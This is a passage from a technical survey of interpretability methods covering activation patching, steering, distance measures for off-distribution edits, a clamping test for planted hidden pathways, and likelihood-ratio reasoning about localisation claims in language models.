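In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) agree that this geometry will be common but reject the word "illusion". They argue that natural activations vary in many directions, and that there is no reason for this variation to avoid the directions that later layers do not use. A correct direction will therefore usually have a disconnected part too.

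Makelov and colleagues detect misleading directions by removing the disconnected part and patching along what remains. If the effect becomes much smaller, they count the direction as misleading. Wu and colleagues applied this test to (0, 0, 1), the correct direction in the toy network. Removing the disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along that gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the correct direction fails the test.

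That calculation depends on scale. The remaining vector has a length of only about 0.45, and rescaling it to length 1 before patching restores the full output of 5. Wu and colleagues note that the original code does rescale, and they expect this to make the mismatch worse, but here it removes the mismatch. But the rescaled test is no better in this network, because the misleading direction passes it too. With a single output, only one direction affects the result, and both candidates reduce to that direction. The toy network is therefore too small to show whether the test works.

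Their objection to the GPT-2 experiment is stronger. They prefer to count how often a patch changes the model's answer to the predicted one. Patching the MLP directions did this in 0% to 4.2% of cases, on a task that GPT-2 solves 91.6% of the time. Directions they had previously found in another model succeeded about 85% of the time, and they interpret 4% as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues instead measured how much of the logit difference disappeared, which also captures partial shifts. So the pathway exists but seldom changes GPT-2's answer, and it is most likely to mislead experimenters who treat a partial shift in logits as evidence of location.

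### Noise that hides a site's role

Off-distribution activations can also make an important site look unimportant. The evidence comes from Zhang and Nanda's comparison of noise corruption with swapped names, on the same "Mary and John" task in GPT-2 small. Some late attention heads, called name movers, copy the correct name to the output. On clean prompts, these heads gave the correct name 58% of their attention on average. Swapping the names kept this pattern, with the two names exchanged. When noise was added to the repeated name's vector, the heads gave 26% of their attention to one name and 21% to the other. The noise disrupted the name movers themselves and also removed the information they needed.

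Zhang and Nanda then restored the clean outputs of the heads that direct the name movers' attention. This fully restored the logit difference after a swap (a recovery of 1.04), but the recovery after noise was only 0.49. The same heads therefore appeared half as important after noise, perhaps because other corrupted information still reached the name movers. Another head, in the first layer, appeared to hurt performance under noise, although it helps on clean prompts.

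### Steered activations that no prompt produces

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that a steered activation differs, with probability 1, from every activation that a prompt can produce at that site.

The proof relies on the fact that prompts are sequences of tokens, so their natural activations are only countably many points in a continuous space. To match a natural activation, a steered activation would have to land exactly on one of these points. For any pair of prompts, the squared distance between the steered activation of one and the natural activation of the other is a smooth function of the model's parameters. If this function is real-analytic (equal to its own Taylor series around every point) and is not zero everywhere, the parameter values at which it is zero have a total probability of zero. There are countably many pairs of prompts,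 so the probability that a match occurs for any of them is also zero.

The argument assumes that the model's activation functions are real-analytic (true of GELU but not of ReLU), that the initial parameters come from a continuous random distribution such as a Gaussian, and that training consists of a finite number of gradient steps. Under these assumptions, the result covers random steering vectors and differences of averages. If someone constructs a vector that forces a match at one token, the activations almost surely differ again at the next. The proof does not cover quantised models, whose numbers have limited precision, and it does not establish how close a steered activation can come to a natural one.

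An activation can be unreachable without being harmful. Adding a random vector a billionth as long as the activation makes it unreachable in the theorem's sense, but would almost never change the output. The theorem applies both to steering that works well and to steering that destroys the text.

Mishra and colleagues steered one-billion-parameter versions of Llama and Gemma and a half-billion-parameter Qwen, using ten prompts for each of two vectors. They then tried to recover each prompt from the activations by testing every token in the vocabulary at each position. They could recover prompts from natural activations, but with steered activations the search always failed at the first token. When they instead took the nearest token at each position, they mostly got the original prompt back, and the model responded to it as if unsteered. Steering had moved the activations away from those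 of the original prompt without bringing them close to those of another.

In Llama they also tried to imitate the steering with examples in the prompt. With 32 or 64 examples the behaviour became similar, but the activations were further from the steered ones than with no examples. Quite different internal states can evidently produce similar behaviour, so a match in behaviour is weak evidence that steering used the same mechanism as a prompt would.

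### Why ability falls as strength grows

*Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a quantitative account of the damage that separates an intervention's effect on preference from its effect on utility. Preference is how strongly the model favours an answer that shows the target trait over a matched answer that does not. Utility is the total probability the model gives to the two answers, which the paper uses to measure whether the model can still do the task.

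They assume that natural activations lie near a low-dimensional surface and that later layers process an activation less reliably the further it is from this surface. For steering strength m, they write the remaining reliability, or validity, as

D(m) = (1 + (m − m₀)²/L)^(−p)

where m₀ is the strength at which validity peaks, L sets how quickly it falls and p sets how steeply it falls at large distances. These constants can differ between positive and negative m. On a log-odds scale, the model is then

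preference = (αm + β)·D(m) + b

utility = β′·D(m) + b′

Here α measures how well the steering vector lines up with the trait, and the other constants describe the unsteered model. Utility depends on m only through validity.

With m₀ = 0, L = 4, p = 1, α = 1, and both β and b at zero, validity is 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 at strengths 1, 2, 4 and 6, and preference is 0.8, 1, 0.8 and 0.6. Doubling the strength from 2 to 4 therefore weakens both the trait and the model's general ability.

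Xu and colleagues fitted these curves to Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, steering one layer in each. The curves explained more than 95% of the variation in most settings. Preference rose in proportion to strength and then levelled off, while utility was highest near zero strength. But the researchers assumed the surface and never measured an activation's distance from it. The preference curve also has nine adjustable constants, so it could fit many smooth shapes. Changing the model's weights produced similar curves. The results describe the trade-off well, but they do not establish that distance from natural activations causes it.

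### Collapse that standard tests miss

In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct towards and away from six personas, such as "evil", "humorous" and "sycophantic". They edited the residual stream at one layer, and another language model rated the coherence of the responses from 0 to 100. Coherence fell in both directions, but earlier and more steeply when they amplified a persona than when they suppressed it.

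Standard tests mostly did not detect this loss of coherence. MMLU scores stayed within about 0.5% of their original values for every persona except "hallucinating", even at strengths where the text had become incoherent. This may be because a multiple-choice question needs only a short answer, while incoherence builds up over a long one. In Qwen, perplexity rose by similar amounts in both directions, although coherence fell more in one than the other. In Llama, perplexity roughly tracked coherence. Scores on a test of instruction following fell, but only after coherence had broken down.

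Steering every layer of four models in the earlier experiment cut MMLU scores sharply, to chance level in two of them. A large drop in MMLU therefore indicates serious damage, but a stable score does not show that the model can still write.

Izawa and colleagues also found that the loss of coherence depended on where they steered. In each model, three attention heads in one layer contributed most to all six personas. Steering only these heads gave the best trade-off between persona and coherence in 20 of 24 comparisons. For humour in Qwen, with coherence of at least 80, steering the three heads could reach an average persona score of 60.7, compared with 17.8 for steering the residual stream after the MLP. They suggest, but did not directly test, that a steering vector from the residual stream picks up unrelated information, which then disturbs other computations.

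### Collapse in a protein model

In *Off-Manifold Collapse in Guided Protein Language Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) started from proteins with low solubility and steered ESM-2, a language model trained on the amino acid sequences of proteins, towards higher solubility at all layers. As the steering strength rose from 0 to 1, the solubility score from a separate classifier rose from 0.12 to 0.38, while the confidence of a program that predicts how proteins fold fell from 0.66 to 0.32. In an extreme case, the model produced a chain made only of the amino acid glycine, and the classifier rated it 0.99 for solubility.

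The activations of the generated sequences shrank towards the natural average. This counts as off-distribution because, in high dimensions, a natural activation is very unlikely to be close to the average in every channel at once. The layer that Zhang and colleagues examined has 1,280 channels. If a natural activation typically differs from the average by about one standard deviation in each channel, its squared distance from the average, in those units, is about 1,280. The measured squared distance was 1,226 without steering and fell to 642 at strength 0.75, close to the 604 of random amino-acid sequences.

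The collapse occurred even though the steering method rescaled each activation to its original length. Folding confidence can also fall without a large change in the distance. In a test on proteins not selected for solubility, steering at strength 2 left the distance close to its unsteered value (1,101 against 1,194), but folding confidence was still clearly lower (0.47 against 0.58).

The rise in the solubility score also depended on the starting proteins. For the unselected proteins, the score fell from 0.51 to 0.37 at strength 0.75. For the low-solubility group, it rose to 0.30 at the same strength, so the gap between the groups shrank from 0.39 to 0.07. This suggests that the classifier was largely scoring the degenerate sequences that both groups had turned into. The classifier was also only 65% accurate on test data, and nobody made the proteins in a laboratory.

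### Several edits at once

Most of this evidence comes from edits within a single layer. The exceptions are the protein sweep, the all-layer steering results and the heads in two neighbouring layers that Zhang and Nanda restored together. Edits stacked across layers can also activate hidden pathways, and these can be harder to find. In the ReLU circuit, suppose two earlier layers each add half of the difference vector and nothing in between responds. Either half alone turns B₁ into (0.25, 0.25, 1, −0.25), which leaves all three units at zero and the output at B. Both halves together make unit 3 fire and change the output, so an experimenter who tested the two edits only separately would miss the hidden pathway.

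Editing more sites can also remove a false effect, by preserving a natural correlation that a single-site edit breaks. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* gives the example of a layer with output h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄, where h₁ and h₂ are always equal on natural inputs and so cancel. Patching only h₂ from a source run with activations (3, 3, −1, −1) into a run with activations (1, 1, 1, 1) changes the output from 1 to −1, the source run's output. Patching h₁ and h₂ together leaves the output at 1, because they still cancel. The paper describes exact cancellation of this kind as unlikely in practical models.

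Steering with the same vector at many layers offers no such benefit by itself, and a small strength at each layer can do as much damage as a large strength at one layer. When Zhang and colleagues steered only layer 17 of the protein model, the activations reached the level of random sequences at a strength of about 6. When they steered all 33 layers, the activations came close to that level at a strength of 0.75 per layer. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different starting proteins, but the strengths across the 33 layers add up to about 25 before rescaling, compared with about 6 for the single layer.

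## Measuring how far an intervention has moved the model

Researchers can look for signs of an off-distribution edit at the edited site, in later layers, or in the text the model writes. Distances at the edited site are the easiest to compute, but they are poor at detecting edits that produce the expected answer through a hidden pathway.

### Distances at the edited site

In the table, x is the activation in the unedited run and x̂ is the edited activation. The vectors x₁ to xₙ are a sample of natural activations from the same site, with mean μ and covariance matrix C. The matrix Pᵢ projects onto the few directions in which the nearest neighbours of xᵢ vary most.

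| Measure | Formula | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Norm ratio | ‖x̂‖ / ‖x‖ | Changes of direction |
| Cosine similarity | (x̂·x) / (‖x̂‖‖x‖) | Changes of length, and small changes beside a large shared component |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | smallest ‖x̂ − xᵢ‖ | Small shifts in unnatural directions, if natural activations are far apart |
| Mahalanobis distance | √((x̂ − μ)ᵀC⁻¹(x̂ − μ)) | Gaps between clusters of natural activations |
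| Local-PCA residual | smallest ‖(I − Pᵢ)(x̂ − xᵢ)‖ | Long moves in directions in which the neighbours vary |
| Earth mover's distance | smallest average distance between the natural and edited sets, over all ways of pairing them | Natural activations inserted into the wrong runs |

Nearest-neighbour distance loses sensitivity in high dimensions, where even natural activations are far apart. If an activation is 20 units from its nearest neighbour, a shift of 5 units at right angles to the line between them raises the distance only to √(20² + 5²), or about 20.6.

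Mahalanobis distance measures the size of a shift in units of standard deviation. If natural activations have a standard deviation of 10 along one axis and 1 along another, with no correlation, a shift of 10 from the mean is a distance of 1 along the first axis and 10 along the second. But the formula treats all natural activations as one cluster. If they form two equal clusters at −5 and 5, the mean is 0, so an activation at 0 has a distance of zero even though no natural activation lies there. An unusually low distance can also indicate a problem, as in the protein model whose activations shrank towards the mean as its sequences degenerated.

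The local-PCA residual is the distance from an edited activation to the nearest flat surface fitted through a natural activation's neighbours. Principal component analysis (PCA) fits each surface by finding the directions in which the neighbours vary most. Moving the edited activation along the surface does not increase the residual, however far it moves.

Earth mover's distance compares whole sets of activations. If an intervention only swapped activations between prompts, the natural and edited sets would be identical and the distance would be zero, even though every activation would be in the run for a different prompt.

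All these measures need a baseline from natural activations. A nearest-neighbour distance of 20 is large if natural activations are typically 5 units from their nearest neighbours, but small if they are typically 50 units away. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* sets its baseline by taking the natural activations that each edit is meant to imitate and measuring their distance from the natural distribution in the same way.

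Two edits can have similar norm ratios and cosines but damage the model's output in different ways. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, steered Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct by subtracting either one feature direction at strength 1,000 or three directions at strength 500 each. The norm ratios were 1.57 and 1.50 respectively, and both edits gave an average cosine of 0.64 with the unedited activation. With one direction, the model drifted into generic talk about strategy, while with three it sometimes kept the layout of a recipe but filled it with meaningless codes such as "Vc. 100+". A detector for such codes flagged 7 of 72 responses with three directions and 1 of 90 with one, compared with 6 of 2,400 with random directions of matching geometry.

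### A worked check against natural variation

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, compared their edits with natural variation in Gemma 3 27B. They gave the model a question and the model's own earlier answer, and asked it to pick one of ten confidence classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Steering the residual stream at the newline right after the answer changed the stated confidence, but steering at the next token did not. The request for a rating came later in the prompt, and the researchers concluded that the model evaluates its answer automatically and stores the result at the newline.

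To check for off-distribution effects, they compared the shifts at layer 25 with the differences among 3,000 natural trials. The steering vectors were about 6% or 15% as long as a typical activation. With the shorter vectors, the edited activation at the newline had a cosine similarity of 0.999 with the unedited one. With the longer vectors, the similarity was 0.992 when steering raised confidence and 0.994 when it lowered confidence.

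Kumaran and colleagues conclude that all the shifts stayed within natural variation, but in their table the cosines for the larger dose fall below the 5th percentile of the cosine between natural trials. At the newline, both values are below that percentile, which is 0.998. At the next token, they are 0.995 and 0.993, and the natural 5th percentile is 0.997. The norm ratios, from 0.91 to 1.10, did stay within the natural range.

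Cosines of 0.998 and 0.992 correspond to angles of 3.6 and 7.3 degrees, because near 1 the cosine changes very little as the angle grows. Natural activations already have cosines above 0.997 with one another, so they must share a large component that dominates the cosine. The natural trials included both very confident and very unconfident answers, so the part that distinguishes them probably makes up only a few per cent of the activation's length. An edit could replace that part with something unnatural and still leave a cosine of 0.998. Subtracting the mean activation before computing the cosine would make the check more sensitive.

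The table's figures for the other interventions are also weak evidence. For patching, the cosine between the clean activation and the corrupted one it replaces is 0.999, but this does not test whether the clean activation fits the corrupted tokens around it. For noising, which in this study means replacing an activation with an average over 100 trials, the cosine is also 0.999. An average is usually closer to individual activations than they are to one another, so a high cosine was almost certain.

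The comparison between positions is more convincing. Corrupting the answer moved the activations at the newline and the next token by similarly small amounts. Restoring the clean activation at the newline recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, and restoring it at the next token recovered −1.4%. A general disturbance of this size is therefore not enough to change the rating. The comparison does not rule out a hidden pathway that reads only from the newline.

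Kumaran and colleagues also transplanted newline activations between trials. Activations from trials with the opposite confidence level shifted the confidence rating towards that level, beyond the disruption caused by activations from trials with a similar level. Each transplanted activation came from an unedited run, so this result depends less on the distance check.

### Planting hidden pathways

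To test whether a distance can detect hidden pathways, researchers need cases where they know which pathway produced the answer. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) made such cases by adding hidden pathways to four older models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. The two tasks were choosing a verb that agrees with a singular or plural subject and choosing "he" or "she" after a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that".

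Each planted unit reads the input z of an MLP after the edited site and outputs

a = ReLU(u·z − b)

where u is a fixed direction. Liu and Chen set the threshold b slightly above the largest value that u·z reached on any benchmark prompt. The unit is therefore silent on all of these prompts and leaves the model's answers to them unchanged. It becomes active only when an edit pushes u·z past the threshold. Each model received 24 such units at a time.

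In three versions of the benchmark, the pathway acts through new units, one existing neuron or 64 existing neurons, and produces abnormal activity in individual neurons. In the fourth and hardest version, it acts through 128 existing neurons but keeps each within its natural range, so only their combination is unnatural.

Liu and Chen ran 1,405,500 interventions across 928 configurations of model, task, site, pathway and random seed. The interventions included whole-activation patches, differences of averages and directions trained with DAS. Liu and Chen reran each intervention with the planted pathways switched off. If a successful intervention then no longer produced the expected answer, they labelled it a wrong-mechanism success.

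They scored each distance by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success has a larger distance than a randomly chosen genuine success. The AUROC is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for guessing.

On the gender task, nearest-neighbour distance and the local-PCA residual scored between 0.21 and 0.46 in every model and with every kind of pathway. On the agreement task, they scored between 0.20 and 0.62. A score below 0.5 means the wrong-mechanism successes tended to be closer to natural activations than the genuine successes were. Mahalanobis distance scored between 0.28 and 0.82 across the two tasks, which is too inconsistent to rely on.

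Liu and Chen suggest that a small, typical-looking shift can change the decision through a planted pathway, while a genuine success often needs a larger shift. Suppose the pathway activates when u·z reaches 2.1, and u·z never exceeds 2 on natural inputs. An edit that raises u·z from 1.9 to 2.2 activates the pathway with a shift of only 0.3. Changing the answer through the natural mechanism might take a shift of 5 in another direction. A smaller distance therefore does not prove that the model used its natural mechanism, because distance combines shifts in all directions while the pathway responds to just one.

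Distance was more informative when failed interventions were included. Nearest-neighbour distance then scored between 0.53 and 0.84 at identifying interventions in which the pathway supplied more than half of the decision margin. Large distances are therefore associated with heavy use of hidden pathways, but this does not help an experimenter decide which successful interventions to trust.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* proposes a test that also measures the effect on the output. The test isolates the part of an edit that lies off the local surface of natural activations and adds that part to other natural activations. If the output barely changes, the shift is classed as harmless. On the planted pathways, the test scored between 0.23 and 0.87, depending on the model, task and pathway.

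### Clamping later neurons to their natural range

Liu and Chen's own test, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), measures how much of a decision depends on abnormal activity after the edited site. It has four steps:

1. Run natural prompts and record the range of each later MLP neuron at the final token, separately for each answer. The range leaves out the lowest and highest 0.1% of values.
2. Run the intervention and note the answer and the logit difference D.
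3. Repeat the intervention, but move any neuron outside its range for that answer back to the nearest limit. Do this layer by layer, so that later layers compute on clamped inputs. Call the new logit difference D′.
4. Divide the lost margin by M, the median size of the logit difference on natural prompts.

The formula is

HPC = max(0, s(D − D′)) / M

where s is 1 if D is positive and −1 if it is negative. If D is 3, D′ is 0.5 and M is 4, the intervention has lost 2.5 of its margin and HPC is 0.625. The test needs only the model and natural prompts, without any labels for hidden pathways.

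Clamping distinguishes the two edited activations in the earlier ReLU circuit, but moving them to the nearest natural average could not. Clamping sets unit 3 to zero, which cancels the flip of B₁. It doesn't affect the flip of B₂ because unit 1 stays within its natural range.

When the pathway was visible in individual neurons, the test identified wrong-mechanism successes with an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 in every model. Liu and Chen treat this as a sanity check, because clamping a planted unit to zero is almost the same operation as switching it off to obtain the label. When every neuron stayed in range, the AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. GPT-2's AUROC was 0.94 on agreement but 0.54 on gender.

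A variant of the test first moves each layer's activations onto a local surface fitted to the 30 nearest natural activations, which can reveal unnatural combinations. On in-range pathways, it scored 0.73 to 0.85 in both Pythia models and 0.85 in Qwen on the agreement task. On the gender task, it scored only 0.48 in Qwen and 0.57 in GPT-2, so no version of the test is reliable for in-range pathways.

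The benchmark also showed that training an intervention can lead it to use a hidden pathway. When the pathways were visible in individual neurons, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes on the gender task got most of their margin from them. On the agreement task, the share ranged from 0.2% in one GPT-2 setting to 76% in one Qwen setting. Liu and Chen then barred DAS from using the direction it had found in the unmodified model and the 32 directions in which the site varied most. DAS still succeeded on 8% to 26% of gender examples, mostly through planted pathways.

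### Results in unmodified models

Liu and Chen applied the clamping test to the same four models without planted pathways. They looked for successes with HPC above 1, meaning that abnormal activity supplied more than a typical natural margin. For whole-activation patches, differences of averages and ordinary DAS, at most 0.8% of successes had HPC above 1 in any combination of model and task.

Restricted DAS gave a different result in Qwen2.5-7B. When barred from its earlier direction and the most variable one, DAS had 154 successes on the agreement task, and 49 of them had an HPC above 1, all at the final token. Under the same restriction in Pythia-6.9B, it had 2,232 successes, none with an HPC above 1. Liu and Chen call those 49 only candidates for wrong-mechanism successes, because nobody knows the true pathway in an unmodified model, and later layers may react to the clamping itself.

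The low rates elsewhere are informative only about some kinds of pathway. In models with planted pathways, the same criterion caught 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes when individual neurons left their range, but at most 2.6% when they stayed within it. The criterion also covers only MLP neurons at the final token, so it could miss pathways through attention heads or earlier positions. In the two largest models, it covered only every second layer.

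### Checks on the model's output

Researchers can measure the edited model's perplexity on fixed, natural text, or the unedited model's perplexity on text that the edited model writes. A collapsed model can do well on the second measure, because repetition lowers perplexity.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen audited methods for detecting broken text. One common detector flags a response if it is under 20 characters, repeats a word at least six times in a row or repeats a character at least 21 times in a row. They compared this detector with lexical diversity, the number of distinct words divided by the total number of words. They expressed diversity as a ratio to that of unsteered responses to the same prompts.

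Steering a feature labelled "AI self-disclaimer" in Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct reduced the share of responses with a disclaimer from 87.5% to 34.4% when the model was asked about its own nature. The model adopted a contemplative voice instead. The loop-and-length detector flagged no responses, but lexical diversity fell to 0.46 of its baseline. Only 12 of 96 responses had varied vocabulary and no repeated five-word phrase, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. Adding three features together reduced diversity to 0.35 of baseline, and the detector again flagged no responses.

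The detector also missed most of the text with meaningless codes, flagging 4.2% of responses. The unsteered model's average negative log-likelihood per token (the logarithm of perplexity) on this text was 4.4 times its baseline, which clearly signalled a problem. But Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that recycled phrases score better on likelihood than a genuine change of style does.

Lexical diversity is not sufficient by itself either. When the researchers suppressed five other sets of three features, diversity ranged from 0.30 to 1.17 times baseline, and the loop-and-length detector flagged 8.3% to 54.2% of responses. So even the set with above-baseline diversity produced some text that the detector flagged as broken.

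A large change in behaviour can pass these checks. Steering a similar feature in Gemma-2-2B-it raised the share of responses in a collective "we" voice from 5.6% to 100%, while diversity stayed at 0.98 of baseline and the detector flagged nothing.

Scores on unrelated benchmarks also help detect lost abilities, although MMLU scores did not reflect most of the incoherence in the persona-steering experiments. None of these output checks can show which mechanism produced the answer.

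### Keeping edits closer to natural activations

Some methods reduce the distance while fitting the edit. The counterfactual latent loss in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* gives each edited activation x̂ a natural target. The target t is the average of natural activations with the properties that the edit should produce, such as the source run's value for one variable and the original value for another. The loss is

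½‖x̂ − t‖² − ½ cos(x̂, t)

so it falls as the edited activation approaches the target in position and direction. The researchers added this loss to DAS training in a seven-billion-parameter Llama-based model. At small weights, it reduced earth mover's distance without lowering the rate at which interventions produced the expected answer.

They also tried a version of the loss that applies only to the directions DAS is aligning, on a synthetic task with ten classes and a small network. Training with this loss alone reduced earth mover's distance from 0.032 with ordinary DAS to 0.007, with almost the same accuracy (99.9% against 99.7%). The resulting directions also transferred better to classes left out of training.

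According to the paper, reducing the distance does not guarantee that hidden pathways are removed. The target can also be unnatural because it is an average. For example, the ReLU circuit does not classify the class A average as class A.

Liu and Chen instead tried penalising unnatural activity in later layers, though only in GPT-2. On the gender task with planted pathways visible in individual neurons, the penalty cut the share of DAS successes that relied mainly on those pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty was less effective when they prevented DAS from using the natural signal. Successes became rarer, but at least 92% of those that remained still relied on planted pathways.

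Covariance-weighted steering has a different aim, which is to change the target feature while disturbing other features as little as possible. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, define the damage from a shift d = x̂ − x as the average squared change along all other feature directions. Since nobody can list those directions, they estimate the damage as

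dᵀΣd

where Σ is the average of hhᵀ over a reference set of natural activations h. Their method, COAST, keeps the activation's length fixed, sets its cosine with the steering direction to a chosen value and searches for the shift with the least damage. If Σ treats all directions alike, the solution is a plain rotation towards the steering direction.

This measure can rank shifts in the opposite order to Mahalanobis distance. Suppose natural activations have mean zero and are uncorrelated along two axes, with variances of 9 and 1. A one-unit shift causes damage of 9 along the first axis and 1 along the second. If the shift starts at the mean, the Mahalanobis distances are 1/3 and 1. COAST penalises the shift less along the second axis because natural activations vary less there, but this also makes the shift more unusual. Minimising this damage could therefore push an activation further off-distribution.

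In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the damage score had a correlation below −0.9 with accuracy on each of six unrelated benchmarks. Nguyen and colleagues obtained the data points by varying the steering strength, so many measures that grow with strength might show a similar correlation. COAST preserved accuracy much better than simple vector addition, but its advantage over plain rotation was small. Compared with plain rotation, accuracy averaged over all strengths was about 0.3 percentage points higher in two of four models and slightly lower in the other two. Perplexity improved by at most 0.11. Steering success was higher in three models, by at most about two points, and lower in the fourth.

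### Measuring again at every later site

When an experiment edits several sites, the experimenter needs to measure the change at each one, because later edits act on activations that earlier edits have already changed. With all the earlier edits active, the experimenter needs to compare the edited activation at each site with the activation just before that edit and with the activation at the same site in an unedited run. If each of 20 edits increases the norm of the residual stream by 5% and the layers in between change nothing, the norm ratio across each edit is 1.05, but the final ratio to the unedited run is 1.05²⁰, or about 2.65.

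Each site also needs its own natural baseline, since the length and spread of activations change with depth. With many sites, some natural activations will look abnormal by chance. If 5% of natural activations exceed the threshold at each of 20 sites, an unedited run will exceed it at one site on average. A better threshold is based on the most extreme value across all the sites in each natural run.

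Activations can also be natural at each site but never occur together in a natural run. One way to detect this is to predict the later activation from the earlier one with a linear map fitted on natural runs, as Poduval and colleagues did for their autoencoders. The prediction error can then be compared with its natural range. The clamping test also has to include the layers between the edits, because a hidden pathway activated by the first edit may already have changed the input to the second.

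## Why many edited sites can leave a localisation claim untestable

An edit can keep every activation within its natural range and still be useless for testing a localisation claim. A result supports a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. Edits at many sites often can't provide this support, because they can produce the same result whether the claim is true or false.

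### Likelihood ratios for one site and for many

The likelihood ratio of a result is its probability if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Multiplying the odds of the claim before the test by this ratio gives the odds after the test.

Suppose the claim is that a model retrieves a landmark's city in the MLP of layer 15. A researcher patches that MLP's output, and the model outputs the correct city again. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that the patch restores the city with probability 0.95 if the claim is true and 0.10 if the model retrieves the city elsewhere. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.10 = 9.5, so a researcher who gave the claim a 50% probability before the test should now give it about 90%.

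Now suppose the researcher patches twenty layers, including layer 15. The probability of success is still 0.95 if the claim is true, but it is 0.90 if the claim is false, because the patch probably includes whichever layer does retrieve the city. The ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, so the probability of the claim rises from 50% to 51%.

Repeating the test helps little, because it would take about 42 independent successes of the twenty-layer patch to match one success of the single-layer patch. Successes on different prompts are also not independent, since the breadth of the patch explains all of them. A failure of the twenty-layer patch would be more informative, halving the odds of the claim (0.05/0.10), but failure is unlikely whether or not the claim is true.

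Researchers can use control runs to estimate how likely an edit is to succeed even if the localisation claim is false. *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (2026) patched clean activations into Qwen2.5-14B, one layer at a time, on perturbed examples that the model had got wrong. Patches in the early third of the layers recovered 73.1% of these examples, compared with 71.1% in the middle third and 42.3% in the late third. A control with random patches recovered 20.5%, more than expected. Early patches succeeded 3.6 times as often as random ones, but only 1.03 times as often as middle ones. A success in an early layer is therefore fair evidence that the content of the patch matters, but almost no evidence that early layers matter more than middle ones.

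### Saturation, collapse and lack of attribution

A joint edit can fail as a test in three ways, and each needs a different remedy.

In saturation, the edit succeeds wherever the model produces the behaviour. Suppose the claim is that layer 15 of a 24-layer model retrieves the city, but another layer actually does. If an experimenter restores the MLP outputs of 20 layers, including layer 15, and each of the other 23 layers is equally likely to be the right one, the patch has a 19/23 (83%) chance of including it. The same problem arises when an experimenter patches activations from a target run into every layer after the claimed one, since this can change the answer regardless of which layer computed it. The edited model looks healthy and gives the predicted answer, so only a comparison with other sites can reveal saturation.

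Collapse mainly affects tests that remove something. Suppose the claim is that twenty layers produce a model's refusals. If ablating those layers leaves the model unable to form a sentence, it will stop refusing harmful requests whether or not the claim is true. The probability that refusals disappear might then be 0.99 if the claim is true and 0.98 if it is false, so losing them is almost no evidence for the claim. The result would be more informative if refusals disappeared while other abilities survived.

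In *CRAFT*, Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) searched medical vision-language models for the attention heads that let a misleading sentence override a correct diagnosis from an image. They kept a head only if removing its output weakened the override by more than one threshold and reduced accuracy on ordinary inputs by less than another. Fewer than 1% of heads met both conditions. However, if editing many sites together always breaks the model, no set of sites can meet the second condition, and the experiment can't test a claim about where the behaviour is located.

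Even when an edit avoids both saturation and collapse, it may be impossible to attribute its effect to particular layers. Eight layers have 2⁸ − 1 = 255 non-empty subsets, and a joint effect does not identify which of these is responsible. A recovery of 0.8 could come from layer 3 alone, from layers 4 and 7 together, or from all eight layers contributing 0.1 each. Testing the layers one at a time would distinguish the first case from the third, but it would find nothing if layers 4 and 7 work only in combination. The joint result can still be good evidence about the eight layers as a set.

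Averaging over different tasks or examples makes attribution harder, because the overall label may describe only some of them. In the larger model of *When Skills Fail to Compose*, the overall effect narrowly missed the threshold for "localised". Of the 18 units in this result, nine met the definition with the first third of the layers, while in eight no third of the layers reached half of the full gain.

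### Causal tracing with ten-layer windows

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) reported the best-known window result in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to find where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. They took 1,000 prompts that the model completed correctly, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", where the answer is "Seattle". Adding noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, here "The Space Needle", reduced the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to 8.47%. They then restored clean activations at chosen sites and measured how much of the probability returned.

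Restoring the output of a single MLP generally had a negligible effect. Meng and colleagues took this to mean that the decisive information builds up over several layers, so they restored ten consecutive MLP outputs at a time. They plotted the result for layers ℓ − 4 to ℓ + 5 at layer ℓ. The best window at the subject's last token, plotted at layer 17, covered layers 13 to 22 of 48. Restoring it raised the probability to 15.0%, recovering about 35% of what the noise had removed.

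This test was not saturated. Restoring ten-layer windows of attention outputs at the same token raised the probability by at most 1.6 percentage points, compared with 6.6 for MLP windows, and MLP windows away from the peak had clearly smaller effects. Meng and colleagues also restored the residual stream at one layer while holding the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. Restoring the lowest layers then lost its effect, but holding attention outputs instead caused no similar change. These results support the claim that middle-layer MLPs matter more than attention at that token, at least under noise corruption, which produces a much higher peak than swapping names.

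They do not support a claim about layer 17. If layer 15 alone were responsible, ten different windows would contain it, and all ten would show the effect. If the effects of single layers add up, an experimenter can still recover them from the windows. Moving the window up by one layer adds layer ℓ + 6 and drops layer ℓ − 4, so

W(ℓ + 1) − W(ℓ) = f(ℓ + 6) − f(ℓ − 4)

where W is the effect of a window and f the effect of a single layer. This calculation fails if the layers interact.

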